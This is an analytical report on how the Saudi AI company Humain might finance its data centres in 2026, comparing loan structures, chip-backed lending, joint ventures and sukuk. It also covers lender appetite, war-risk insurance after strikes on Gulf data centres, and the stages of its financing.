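Davis told Hancock that the planned listing was as much a "funding-discipline decision" as a way to cash in, because PIF has said explicitly that its companies must draw less on the state. Mohammed Soliman also sees bringing in outside investors as preparation for a deal with Washington like G42's, possibly including majority American ownership, to keep access to chips.

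The evidence for financial discipline is stronger. PIF began cutting budgets in 2024, and Humain announced the AirTrunk partnership nine months before Washington gave the UAE better export terms. The financial pressure also affects companies that don't need advanced chips. According to Martin, PIF took representatives of Humain, the hotel developer Red Sea Global and a Riyadh business district to New York in September 2026 to meet Blackstone, KKR and other investors. They went to introduce themselves rather than to raise money for a particular project.

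Humain's largest completed share sale was to Aramco, which also fits Soliman's explanation badly. American money in a fund or a single data centre would leave Humain itself Saudi-owned, and PIF and Aramco would have to give up more than half of the company to create an American majority. Access to chips may still influence which investors Humain prefers. Offering an American company a large stake in Humain itself, especially for less than other buyers would pay, would be much better evidence that chips are the main motive.

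## Choosing the form of the borrowing

If the owners paid 30% of the cost of the first 250 MW, Humain would have to borrow the other 13.9 billion riyals. It could borrow in its own name, set up separate companies to borrow, or share a data centre with its tenant, and the money could come from banks or from bond investors. Each choice affects the interest rate and who bears the loss if the rent stops. Maccioni's sources did not describe the form of the package in the May report.

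### A loan to Humain itself

The simplest form is a corporate loan, which Humain would repay from all its income. The lenders would have a claim on everything Humain owns, including its shares in SpaceX. If a data centre in Riyadh stood empty, Humain would still have to repay the loan. Its shareholders would bear the loss first, but if Humain ran out of money, all its lenders would suffer too.

This form suits a company with steady income from several businesses, and it can also pay for a project that is too young to have customers. Humain has such a project but lacks the steady income, so lenders would probably ask PIF or Aramco for a guarantee. With a full guarantee, they would base the interest rate mainly on the guarantor's credit. The shareholder that gave the guarantee would bear the loss if Humain failed to repay, which PIF is trying to avoid by telling its companies to rely less on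 its money.

A completion guarantee is a narrower promise. The shareholder covers cost overruns and debt payments only until the data centre opens. This would address the weakness of a builder as small as MIS, but lenders would bear the risk that customers leave later.

Without a guarantee, lenders to Humain would also be repaid from a project's assets only after the project's own lenders. If a project company owed 7 billion riyals and sold its data centre for 8 billion, its lenders would take 7 billion, leaving 1 billion for Humain and its lenders. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, shows what this can cost. In April 2026 it was adding to an issue of unsecured notes, which give investors no claim on particular assets, with interest of 9.75% a year. A month later it borrowed against chips at 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, the main American benchmark rate, which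 would be 8% if SOFR were 3.5%.

### Project finance for one campus

To use project finance, Humain would transfer one campus's land rights, building contract, power connection and customer contracts to a separate company, which would borrow the money. Lenders would take security over the company's shares as well as its assets, so that they could sell the whole campus as a working business rather than sell its equipment separately.

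Customers pay their rent into a bank account that the lenders control. The money first covers running costs, then interest and principal, then any reserve the contract requires. Humain receives what remains. If income falls, payments to Humain stop first, then the reserve shrinks, and the lenders lose money only after that.

Lenders measure the margin for error with the coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = cash available to pay lenders in a year ÷ interest and principal due that year

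At a ratio of 1.3, the campus has 130 riyals for every 100 due, and its cash can fall by 23% before it misses a payment. Contracts usually stop payments to the owners when the ratio falls below one level, and put the borrower in default below a lower one. Lenders can therefore intervene while the borrower is still paying them.

Humain's partner AirTrunk closed a loan of this general kind in October 2026. It borrowed A$4.25 billion (about $3 billion) from 32 local and international institutions for SYD3, a campus in western Sydney (Tjaardstra, 2026, *AirTrunk taps green loan for Sydney data centre campus buildout*). This is a green loan, so the money has to go to a project that meets environmental criteria. AirTrunk expects to finish construction by mid-2028, according to *AirTrunk secures A$4.25b green loan for SYD3 Western Sydney expansion* (Eco News, 2026). Three months before the Sydney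 loan, AirTrunk borrowed $2.325 billion from 30 institutions for a campus in Malaysia. That loan was similar, and is described as project finance in *AirTrunk secures USD $2.325 billion green financing* (Tarre, 2026).

The Next Web's *Blackstone's AirTrunk seeks $3bn loan for one Sydney data centre* reports that SYD3 will have more than 400 MW, so the loan comes to at most 28 million riyals per megawatt, three quarters of the price per megawatt of a Humain building. AirTrunk could attract 32 lenders partly because of its record. It has more than 1.2 GW of capacity on five Australian campuses and about A$38.4 billion of committed debt worldwide, while Humain has not yet finished a large campus.

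The Sydney loan is also short. The Business Times' *Blackstone's AirTrunk seeks A$4.3 billion loan for Sydney data centre project* (2026) described it in June as a five-year deal. If the final loan kept that term, it will fall due in late 2031, little more than three years after the campus is finished and long before rent could repay it. AirTrunk would then have to refinance it with a new loan.

Banks like short terms because they can change the price or leave when the loan matures. The borrower takes the risk that by then interest rates have risen or lenders no longer want to fund data centres. AirTrunk has refinanced on a large scale, reporting a A$16 billion deal that covered sites in Singapore and Melbourne. But White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* warns that refinancing older data centres may be difficult, because new chips can require better power and cooling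 systems and tenants may move to newer buildings.

Project finance suits a campus with a known price, a reliable builder and tenants on long leases. It is slow to arrange because lenders have to check every contract. It is also a poor fit for a site where Humain has ordered 50 MW and hopes to fill the rest later.

### Loans against chips and customer contracts

A chip loan works the same way, but the asset has a shorter life. Humain would sign a customer, then set up a company to buy the chips and take over the contract. The loan would be secured on the chips, the contract and the shares in the company. The contract is normally the best security, because the chips lose value every month and American export rules limit who could buy them in Saudi Arabia.

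CoreWeave has borrowed this way more than once in 2026, and its loans give a good idea of what lenders charge for different contracts. In August it closed a $2.6 billion loan through a subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged the loan and sold it to investors. The loan lasts about five years, while the customer contracts average about three, according to CoreWeave (2026).

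The customer contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type had lasted until the debt matured, as Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) notes. This time lenders accepted the risk that customers would not renew, but wanted a higher return for it. The arrangers first offered the loan to investors at 4.25 to 4.5 points above SOFR. The final margin was 5.5 points, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). CoreWeave described the loan as oversubscribed, but the higher margin made that easier to achieve.

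| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers | Meta, reportedly | Two contracts | Several, in AI, finance and technology |
| Contracts last as long as the loan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moody's rating | A3 | Ba2 | Ba2 |
| Margin above SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Loan matures | March 2032 | November 2031 | September 2031 |

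According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the March loan was the first of its kind with an investment-grade rating, which means that rating agencies consider default unlikely. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion backed the loan. The margin comes from a CoreWeave filing on financialreports.eu, and the terms of the May loan come from CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

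The May and August loans have the same Moody's rating and nearly the same maturity, so the extra point in August is a rough estimate of what lenders charge when the contract ends before the loan does. It is rough because the customers differed and because CoreWeave's shares had lost about half their value since June, which may have made investors more nervous. The increase from March to May was larger, at 2.25 points, although the contracts were long enough to cover the loan in both cases. Lenders seem to have charged more for weaker customers than for shorter contracts. This suggests that Humain might save more by replacing a start-up with a company like Meta than by persuading the start-up to sign for two extra years.

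CoreWeave also guarantees the August loan, so lenders can claim against the parent as well as the subsidiary. The guarantee adds limited protection because CoreWeave owed $25.15 billion and had $2.24 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of March, and a collapse in demand for chips would hurt both companies at once. A guarantee from Humain would have the same flaw, but one from Aramco would depend less on demand for chips because Aramco's income comes mainly from oil.

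A lender can also refuse to release money until customers have signed. In February 2026 Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company, arranged a $10 billion loan from funds led by Blackstone. Firmus can draw the money only against signed long-term contracts with hyperscalers and other strong customers, according to Milbank (2026). On those terms, Humain could announce $10 billion of financing but, judging by its publicly known contracts, be unable to draw any of it.

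### A joint venture with the tenant

A large technology company may want a data centre without paying for all of it or taking all the debt onto its own accounts. It can set up a joint venture with an investor, take a minority stake and rent the whole site. The joint venture owns the site, and the investor borrows part of its contribution.

Meta used this form for Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. They agreed to fund about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes, according to Meta (2025). The money covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds to PIMCO and other investors. *AI Data Centers* (Werlé, Hamady and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rating agency S&P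 rated the bonds A+ and that they yielded 6.58%.

Hyperion's first stage is for 2 GW, the same capacity as in the May report on Humain, and its budget, excluding chips, is five times the reported Humain package.

The leases alone look too weak to support such a good rating. Meta committed to only four years, with options to extend, whereas leases of this type typically last at least ten, according to Bisnow. To compensate, Meta gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves in that period and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta has to pay the venture the difference, up to a cap. The real cap and values are not public, but if the guaranteed value were $20 billion, the cap $5 billion and the campus worth $14 billion when Meta left, Meta would pay $5 billion of the $6 billion shortfall and the investors would bear the rest. Bondholders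 are therefore relying on Meta's credit well beyond the fourth year.

White & Case notes that hyperscalers renting from these ventures usually bear the risk of delays and cost overruns, and frequently also pay property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of rent. When a venture's income falls, the tenant's guarantees cover the first losses, then the owners lose their equity, and bondholders lose money only after that.

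Humain could contribute land and a grid connection at Al Sa'ad, while an investor such as Blackstone supplied most of the cash and AWS or another hyperscaler rented the campus. Humain would give up much of the ownership and need a tenant willing to make promises like Meta's. Humain could not make those promises itself in the tenant's place, because the bonds in Meta's deal got their rating from a tenant that could easily afford to pay. No tenant is publicly known to have offered Humain such terms.

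### Bonds and sukuk

A bond is a loan that the borrower divides into small pieces and sells to many investors, who can trade them. Humain, a project company or a joint venture could issue bonds. As with a bank loan, who bears a loss depends on which of them borrowed the money and what security it gave.

Bonds can last longer than bank loans, and insurers and pension funds buy them because they want steady income for decades. They are less convenient during construction, because the borrower usually receives the whole sum on the first day and pays interest on money it has not yet spent. Suppose Humain raised 2.6 billion riyals at 7%, spent it evenly over a year and earned 4% on the unspent part. The unspent money would cost it about 39 million riyals. With a bank loan, it would instead pay a fee on the money it had not yet drawn, which would come to about 7 million riyals at the 0.5% CoreWeave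 pays. A bond's terms are also harder to change later, because the borrower has to win the votes of hundreds of investors instead of negotiating with a few banks. Many developers therefore build with bank loans and issue bonds once the data centre is open and earning rent.

Sukuk are the Islamic counterpart of bonds. Islamic law forbids interest, so investors buy certificates that entitle them to a share of the income from an asset. In a common form, Humain would sell a data centre to a company created for the purpose, which would pay for it by selling certificates. Humain would then rent the data centre back, and the rent would go to the certificate holders. When the certificates matured, Humain would buy it back at a price agreed at the start. On 1 billion riyals of sukuk, Humain might pay 70 million a year in rent and 1 billion at maturity, as it would on a 7% bond.

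The asset behind a sukuk does not always protect investors. In many sukuk, holders cannot sell the asset to an outsider if the issuer stops paying. They can only demand that the issuer buy it back, so they rank with the issuer's unsecured lenders. In other sukuk, the issuer actually sells the asset to the holders, who can seize it if payments stop. A buyer of Humain's sukuk would need to know which kind it was getting. Humain's main reason to issue sukuk would be to reach Saudi and other Gulf investors who cannot buy ordinary bonds.

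### An illustration for 100 MW

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Humain's accounts or any known loan offer. They use the building and chip prices estimated above. The 7% rate on the building is slightly more than Hyperion's bonds yielded, and the 9% rate on the chips is CoreWeave's August margin added to a benchmark of 3.5%.

For a loan *L* at interest rate *i*, repaid in *n* equal annual payments, each payment is *L* × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*n*).

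| | Building | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3.75 billion riyals | 4.4 billion riyals |
| Loan (70%) | 2.63 billion | 3.08 billion |
| Interest rate | 7% | 9% |
| Repayment period | 15 years | 5 years |
| Annual payment | 288 million | 792 million |
| Cash needed for a coverage ratio of 1.3 | 375 million | 1.03 billion |

The chips cost only 17% more than the building, but their annual payments are almost three times as large, mostly because their repayment period is shorter. Per megawatt, the payments are close to those in the earlier example, because a smaller loan offsets the higher interest rates.

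Suppose one company owns the building and rents it for 375 million riyals a year to another company, which owns the chips. The chip company also pays about 205 million for electricity at the industrial tariff. To have 1.03 billion left for its lenders, it must earn about 1.61 billion a year, ignoring staff and repairs. With 32,000 chips, that is about $1.52 per chip for every hour of the year, or $2.17 if customers pay for 70% of the hours. Humain would have to charge much more if its chips cost as much as Huang's figures imply.

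The same example shows the risk of refinancing. If Humain had to repay the building loan after five years, as AirTrunk may have to, it would still owe 2.02 billion riyals, or 77% of what it borrowed. Refinancing that balance at 9% over the remaining ten years would raise annual payments from 288 million to 315 million riyals and lower the coverage ratio from 1.3 to 1.19. Humain could afford the higher payments, provided it could find a lender to refinance the loan.

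### When the customer leaves before the chips are paid for

Suppose the chip customer has a three-year contract and leaves when it ends. Humain finds new customers at lower prices, and the cash available to the chip lenders falls by 40%, to about 618 million riyals a year. Debt payments are 792 million a year, so the coverage ratio is 0.78 and the chip company is short by 174 million in each of the fourth and fifth years.

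In this example, a 26% fall in revenue, from $1.52 to about $1.13 per chip per hour, would cut the cash available to lenders by 40%. The chip company's rent and electricity bills stay the same, so the entire loss comes out of that cash. Rental prices for a three-year-old chip could easily fall that far if newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

If a single company had borrowed for both the building and the chips, it would have only 992 million riyals to pay the 1.08 billion due. It would default, and the lenders could seize a building that was still worth renting. Lenders who had expected 15 years of safe payments from the building would have been exposed to the risk of chips that last five years. They would have charged more from the start or lent less.

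With separate loans, the building company can still collect its 375 million and pay its lenders, while the chip company's owners and lenders deal with the shortage. Each group of lenders also takes a risk it understands. Infrastructure banks and insurers can make long, low-interest loans against the building, and investors who know the chip market can make short loans at higher rates. Infra's two loans to Humain already separate chips from longer-lived assets. Humain's planned fund for 250 MW, apparently for buildings only, could eventually support 1 GW, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Saudi Humain targets $2.5 billion fund to build data centres* (2026, in Arabic).

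Separate loans protect the building less well when Humain owns both companies, because the chip company is then the building's only tenant, and the building could be left empty if that company goes bankrupt. The chip company's lenders would have a good reason to keep paying the rent, since chips earn nothing without power and cooling, but they might prefer to sell the chips and leave. Loan contracts can also link the debts of separate companies. CoreWeave's May loan, for example, has a cross-default clause, under which a default on certain other debts counts as a default on this one. The building would be much safer with a lease from a hyperscaler, or with a promise from Aramco to pay the rent if the chip company could not.

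### Faster repayment, reserves and re-leasing

The most direct way to protect the chip lenders is to have Humain repay the whole loan within the three-year contract. The annual payment on 3.08 billion riyals would rise from 792 million to 1.22 billion, more than all of the chip company's cash. If prices stayed the same and lenders still wanted a ratio of 1.3, they could lend only 2 billion riyals, or 46% of the cost of the chips. The owners would have to put in 2.4 billion riyals instead of 1.3 billion, and few young companies can raise that much equity for every 100 MW.

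A cash sweep is less demanding. In the first three years, the chip company has about 238 million riyals a year left after paying its lenders. If half of this repaid debt early, the company would owe 1 billion riyals at the end of the third year instead of 1.39 billion. Lenders could then reduce the remaining payments to 571 million a year, which the company could just afford from the 618 million it would have available. But Humain would receive less profit in the early years, when it wanted money for its next data centre.

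A reserve equal to six months of debt payments would also work if cash fell by no more than 40%. It would hold about 396 million riyals, slightly more than the 348 million shortfall over the two years. If cash fell by 60%, the reserve would last only about a year. Someone would also have to supply the money, which equals 9% of the cost of the chips. An older CoreWeave loan agreement sets a minimum cash balance of $100 million until August 2027, $75 million for the following year and $50 million after that. A falling minimum makes sense when contracts last as long as the debt, but with a three-year contract and a five-year loan, the reserve should be largest at the end of the third year.

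CoreWeave's August lenders are counting on re-leasing, or renting the same chips to someone else. Their loan agreement lets CoreWeave renew old contracts or find new customers, subject to certain criteria. In the illustration, Humain would need to keep 77% of the original cash to pay its lenders on time. Even a new customer who brought in more than that might arrive too late. If the chips stood idle for six months and then brought in 80% of the original cash, the chip company would be about 570 million riyals short in the fourth year, because it would still owe rent on the building while it earned nothing. It could pay in full in the fifth year.

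Whether this is a reasonable bet depends on how long old chips stay useful. In August 2026, CoreWeave said its capacity was "sold out", and it had $104 billion of signed business still to deliver (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). When capacity is that scarce, customers will rent older chips because they cannot get new ones. Shorter contracts can also command higher prices, so Humain might earn enough in the first three years to make up for earning less later. But this relies on the shortage lasting until about 2030, and companies are building as fast as they can to end it. Customers can also leave Riyadh more easily than Humain can replace them, because some buyers worry about war and others may not meet the conditions of its export licence.

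Humain would probably need both a sweep of half the surplus and a six-month reserve. Together they would protect lenders against a much larger fall than either would alone, and they would cost the owners less than repayment in three years. Lenders who could not get both would have good reason to insist on a longer contract or a shareholder guarantee.

### Which forms Humain could use first

For the first 250 MW, separate loans for buildings and chips look like the best fit. Humain could borrow for the buildings first, with a shareholder guaranteeing that loan until they open, and borrow for chips only as customers sign. The first loan would pay for assets that any tenant could use. If a hyperscaler preferred to bring its own chips, Humain would not be left with a loan for chips it did not need.

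A single loan with a full guarantee from PIF would be quicker and cheaper. If the guarantee reduced the interest rate to 5.5% for both buildings and chips, Humain would save about 147 million riyals in the first year on 100 MW. But PIF would be providing the guarantee for free unless it charged a fee, and the Saudi state would still bear the risk of empty data centres. That might be acceptable for one site, but at the same prices and the same 70% share, 2 GW would require about 114 billion riyals of debt, about 16% of what PIF and the companies it controls already owed at the end of 2025.

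Private credit funds could lend where banks would not, for example against chips with three-year contracts. White & Case says private credit costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than bank construction loans. That difference would add about 46 million to 62 million riyals to the first-year cost of the chip loan above. A Hyperion-style venture would have to wait for a tenant with strong credit, and long-term bonds or sukuk would have to wait until the buildings are open and earning rent.

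## Finding lenders and insuring against war damage

Few lenders would want to hold all 13.9 billion riyals ($3.7 billion) of debt for the first 250 MW, so Humain would need a group of them. They would have to consider what happens if a missile or drone destroys the data centre before the loan is repaid, because Iranian drones have already put Amazon data centres in the Gulf out of action.

### Who could lend

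| Lender | Usual currency | Typical length | Main limit for Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi banks | Riyals | Up to about 15 years for strong projects | Other Saudi projects need the same money |
| International banks | Dollars | Often 5 to 7 years | Each bank takes a small share and limits its lending to one country |
| Private credit funds | Dollars | About 5 to 7 years | High interest rates and strict conditions |
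| Bond investors | Dollars or riyals | 5 to 30 years | They usually want a credit rating and steady income |
| Export credit agencies | Dollars, euros and others | Up to about 15 years, less for chips | They support only their own country's exports |

**Saudi banks** are the natural first choice because they know Humain's shareholders and can lend in riyals, the currency in which builders such as MIS price their contracts. Their loans to the private sector total 3.4 trillion riyals, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out* (2026). Debt for the first 250 MW would add 0.4% to that total, and debt for all 2 GW would add about 3.4%.

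The loan is harder to raise than that suggests, because the banks have already lent the 3.4 trillion. For several years before the war, their lending grew faster than their deposits, and they borrowed abroad to make up the difference. Banks also limit how much they lend to connected companies, so a bank that has lent heavily to PIF's airlines and housing developers may have little room left to lend to Humain.

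Saudi Arabia fixes the riyal at 3.75 to the dollar, so its interest rates usually follow American ones. Pavithran, Menon and Lacsina write in *Iran reports more tanker blasts in Hormuz* that the US Federal Reserve was due to decide on rates in the second week of December 2026, and that President Trump was pressing for a cut. A rise or cut of half a percentage point would change Humain's yearly interest bill on 13.9 billion riyals by about 70 million riyals.

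**International banks** can lend more in total, but each takes a small share. AirTrunk's loans in Sydney and Malaysia averaged about $94 million and $78 million per lender. At those averages, Humain would need 40 to 48 lenders for the first 250 MW and well over 300 for 2 GW. A few large banks might take much bigger shares, but they would probably want a better track record than Humain has.

**Private credit funds** can lend much larger sums, as Blackstone's $10 billion loan to Firmus shows. They lend mostly in dollars, which suits Humain because it buys chips in dollars. But Blackstone made that loan to an Australian company before the war, and attached strict conditions.

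**Bond investors** already hold a lot of AI-related debt. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, puts the total at $1.4 trillion, the largest segment of the American market for investment-grade corporate bonds. Funds that limit their holdings in any one industry may have to turn down new AI borrowers or ask them for a higher return. A Humain bond backed by PIF might avoid this problem, because investors could treat it as Saudi state debt.

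**Export credit agencies** are government bodies that lend, or guarantee other lenders' loans, to help their country's companies sell abroad. Under rules that most rich countries follow, they can generally finance up to 85% of an export contract. The chips for 250 MW would cost about 11 billion riyals at Infra's rate, so an agency could in principle support 9.4 billion. The US Export-Import Bank is the obvious candidate, but much of the price may not count as an American export because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. European, Japanese or Korean agencies could support transformers, generators and cooling equipment. None of these agencies is publicly known to have offered Humain anything.

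### Competition for the same money

Alvarez & Marsal estimates that 2.5 to 3 GW of new data centre capacity in Saudi Arabia would cost $28 billion to $42 billion, or $11 million to $14 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Debt would cover $14 billion to $32 billion of that, depending on how much the owners put in. Chips at Infra's rate would add $29 billion to $35 billion.

The estimate therefore cannot be compared directly with the $43 billion calculated above for Humain's 2 GW, because that figure includes chips. Humain's buildings alone would cost about $20 billion, nearly half of the consultancy's highest figure.

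Alvarez & Marsal also give a base case in which the country adds only about 620 MW by 2030 and needs $3.5 billion to $7 billion of debt. Humain's planned 2 GW is more than three times that capacity, so the base case implies that Humain will not finish most of it by 2030.

Saudi banks could easily supply the debt in the base case. They are probably unwilling to assemble the $32 billion on their own, according to Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026). It would equal only 3.5% of their loan book, but other projects under Vision 2030, the government's plan to diversify the economy, are seeking $100 billion to $150 billion from the same lenders. Alvarez & Marsal sell advice on raising debt, so have some interest in making it look difficult. Their first recommendation, to sign the main customer before approaching lenders, is still sound, though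 awkward for Humain.

Humain's request is tiny by global standards. The reported 20 billion riyals is 0.14% of the $3.9 trillion that the International Energy Agency forecasts for 2026 to 2030, a figure Maccioni cited. The full cost of 2 GW is about 1.1% of that total.

But the same lenders can choose projects with much stronger tenants. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and should spend 75% more in 2026, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Much of the global building boom relies on project companies and joint ventures, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, and these deals compete directly with Humain's. One debt sale raised $38 billion for two data centres tied to the software company Oracle, according to the consultancy BCG. That is seven times the reported Humain package.

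The IEA also warns that the pace of building will be sensitive to market sentiment and expected returns on AI, because data centres now depend on capital markets. Humain could therefore struggle to borrow after a fall in American technology shares, even if its own customers were paying on time. The IEA is an energy body that forecasts electricity demand, so its warning is weaker evidence of financial danger than a bank regulator's would be.

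### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began a campaign of strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says deal to end Mideast war 'declaration of US defeat'* (2026). The next day, drone strikes damaged the three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. But an attacker can choose to hit several zones at once. The strikes put two of the UAE region's three zones out of action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. More than 109 services failed or slowed down, The Free Press Journal reports, and another strike hit an AWS building in Bahrain later in March.

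At first AWS said only that "objects" had started a fire, that the authorities had cut the power and that restoration would take at least a day, according to Tuoi Tre News. More than six months later, AWS still could not reactivate some of the sites, according to AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). A borrower with a reserve of six months' debt payments would have used it up by then.

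AWS has confirmed the strikes and the damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, saying the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Whether or not that was true, the stated reason is a problem for Humain, because the tenants that lenders most want, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are also the ones most likely to make a building a target.

### The war in December 2026

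Iran and the United States stopped fighting in April and signed a memorandum in June that opened 60 days of negotiations, according to Joseph's *Months of war fundamentally change Iran-Gulf ties* (2026). No lasting settlement followed. By early December the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, according to *Middle East conflict* by Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues.

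The more immediate danger to Humain comes from Yemen, where the civil war restarted in July. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned group that controls the capital, have since fired missiles and drones at Saudi airports, oil facilities and office buildings, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia says it destroyed ballistic missile launched by Yemen's Houthis* (2026). Several attacks have hit places close to Humain's business:

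- On 13 October a ballistic missile damaged the top three floors of a building at Aramco's headquarters, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Saudi Aramco administrative building attacked, limited fire reported* (2026).
- An attack later that month killed two people at the airport in Dammam, where Humain has a data centre site. Washington ordered nonessential staff to leave the kingdom, according to Ynet's *Houthis claim strikes on Saudi defense ministry and Aramco* (2026).
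- In November an attack damaged PIF's 80-storey tower in Riyadh, according to Outlook India's *Houthi Attacks On Saudi Arabia* (2026).

On 5 December, Saudi-led forces shot down another missile and a drone heading for Riyadh. AFP's *Saudi-led coalition says downed missile, drone headed for Riyadh* (2026) describes the attacks as almost daily. Days earlier, debris from an intercepted missile tore a hole in a city-centre office tower and wounded four people, so even a successful interception can cause damage. None of these reports names a data centre as a target.

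The fighting also threatens deliveries. Ships from Asia reach Saudi Arabia's Gulf ports through the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran reported a tanker explosion in early December. They reach its Red Sea ports through the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, which the Houthis have been advancing towards. Chips can come by air, but large transformers normally come by sea. Ships from Europe can still reach the Red Sea ports through the Suez Canal.

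### What insurance covers

Ordinary property insurance covers fire, storms and accidents but usually excludes war, because a war can damage hundreds of insured buildings in a week and bankrupt the insurer. Policies that cover a building during construction usually exclude war too. Cargo insurance can include it, but generally only while the goods are on the ship and for a short time after they reach port, so a transformer waiting on the dock in Dammam could be uninsured against a missile.

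Owners can buy terrorism cover separately, but it typically excludes war too. The Saudi-led coalition calls the Houthis a "terrorist militia", but an insurer could argue that a Houthi missile strike is an act of war because the group controls Yemen's capital. A political violence policy avoids much of this argument by covering terrorism, civil war and war between states together.

Such a policy can also replace lost income, but many policies do so only if the insured building itself is damaged. On 1 March, an AWS zone in Bahrain went down because of a power problem after a nearby explosion. To insure against a similar outage, Humain would need cover that included the substations and power lines serving its building.

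Political-risk insurance is broader and can protect a lender or investor against a government seizing the project or blocking transfers of money abroad, as well as against political violence. Private insurers, export credit agencies and the World Bank Group's MIGA sell it. A lender's policy typically covers missed loan payments if one of these events causes the default.

Insurers often sell war cover for only a year at a time and can cancel it at short notice, while a building loan may last 15 years. They also limit how much they will cover in one place. At the Saudi prices above, 100 MW of buildings and chips would cost 8.15 billion riyals, and a 1 GW campus about 82 billion ($22 billion). Humain could insure the largest loss one attack is likely to cause, rather than the campus's full value. It could reduce that loss by spreading buildings across the Al Sa'ad campus and giving them separate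 substations.

No one has published a price for insuring Humain's data centres. In the earlier example of a 100 MW site with a coverage ratio of 1.3, an annual premium of 1% of the insured value would cost 82 million riyals and lower the ratio to 1.22. A 4% premium would leave just enough to pay the lenders. Humain could pass the cost on to customers, but those who could rent in a safer country might refuse to pay it.

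### Who bears the rest of the loss

Loan contracts usually require the borrower to keep the project insured and direct large insurance payments to the lenders first. If a missile destroyed the 100 MW site in the example soon after opening, Humain would owe about 5.7 billion riyals. With 5 billion of war cover, the lenders would lose 700 million and the owners their entire 2.4 billion. With 7 billion, the lenders would be repaid in full and the owners would recover 1.3 billion. Without cover or a guarantee, the lenders could lose nearly all their money, because Humain's project company would have nothing else to repay them with.

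Customer contracts would not fill the gap. Even a take-or-pay clause does not normally make a customer pay for capacity that no longer exists. Contracts commonly excuse both sides from their obligations during a war and give builders extra time, but interest on the loan continues to accrue.

The hardest negotiation is often over what happens if war insurance becomes unavailable or too expensive. Borrowers want a clause that would then excuse them from buying it, which leaves the lenders uninsured when the danger is greatest. Lenders may then ask a shareholder to guarantee the debt against war damage, or insist on the right to stop releasing money. That right gives them good protection before construction starts, but if they stop after paying for half a building, their collateral may be unusable.

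The Saudi state could take on the war risk by offering a guarantee that covers only war damage. This would cost it nothing if no attack succeeded, and lenders would still have to judge the ordinary risks, such as those involving customers and construction. But a war that damaged Humain's data centres might also damage the oil facilities whose revenue would fund the guarantee.

### Whether lenders have stayed in the market

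PIF sold $7 billion of bonds in May, which shows that international investors were still willing to lend to Saudi borrowers after the March strikes. The sale is good evidence about PIF's credit but little evidence about lending to data centres, because bondholders expect PIF to repay them whether or not any one building survives. PIF also sold the bonds after the April ceasefire and before the Houthi attacks began in July.

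Infra's loans to Humain are more relevant because they pay for chips and grid connections, and because Infra signed them in November, when Riyadh was already under attack. But Infra is a state lender with reasons to support Humain that a private bank does not have.

Developers have kept building. In September, for example, DataVolt was trying to shorten the development of its $1 billion data centre at Neom (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). But a developer's plans are weak evidence of what a bank would accept.

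There is less direct evidence of delay or higher prices. Humain has not announced a commercial bank loan since the strikes, but the war may not be the reason, because the company had no finished campus or publicly known binding contract to offer lenders. The American order to withdraw staff may slow a deal, because lenders normally send engineers to inspect a site before they commit. Each extra percentage point that lenders charged for war risk would cost Humain about 139 million riyals a year on the first 250 MW.

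The most likely early lenders are therefore Saudi state bodies and Saudi banks, which are already exposed to the country's war risk through the rest of their business. Foreign banks can lend to safer data centres elsewhere and would probably want the Saudi state to cover war damage before lending.

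## Checking how far the financing has got

By early December 2026 Humain had signed two loans with Infra, but no lender had publicly agreed to provide any of the package described in the May report. News coverage can make the loans and the package sound similarly far along.

### The stages and the evidence for each

| Stage | What would show it publicly | Infra's loans | Goldman package |
|---|---|---|---|
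| Mandate | The borrower or the bank confirms the appointment | No adviser known | Reported, from two anonymous sources |
| Agreed terms | A term sheet or framework agreement | Non-binding framework, January 2026 | None known |
| Signed loan | The lender, borrower, amount and signing date | Signed 8 November 2026 | None known |
| Financial close | A statement that the loan has closed | Not announced | None known |
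| Money drawn | The borrower's or lender's accounts | Not published | None known |
| Data centre in operation | Customers using it and paying | Not announced | None known |

A bank with a mandate usually approaches lenders privately, but the news sometimes leaks. In *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that JPMorgan was "sounding out lenders" for Volta. A similar story about Goldman would show that Humain's package had moved past preparation.

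The next stages are agreed terms, signing and financial close. Signing and financial close can happen on the same day for a simple loan, but they can be months apart for a construction project.

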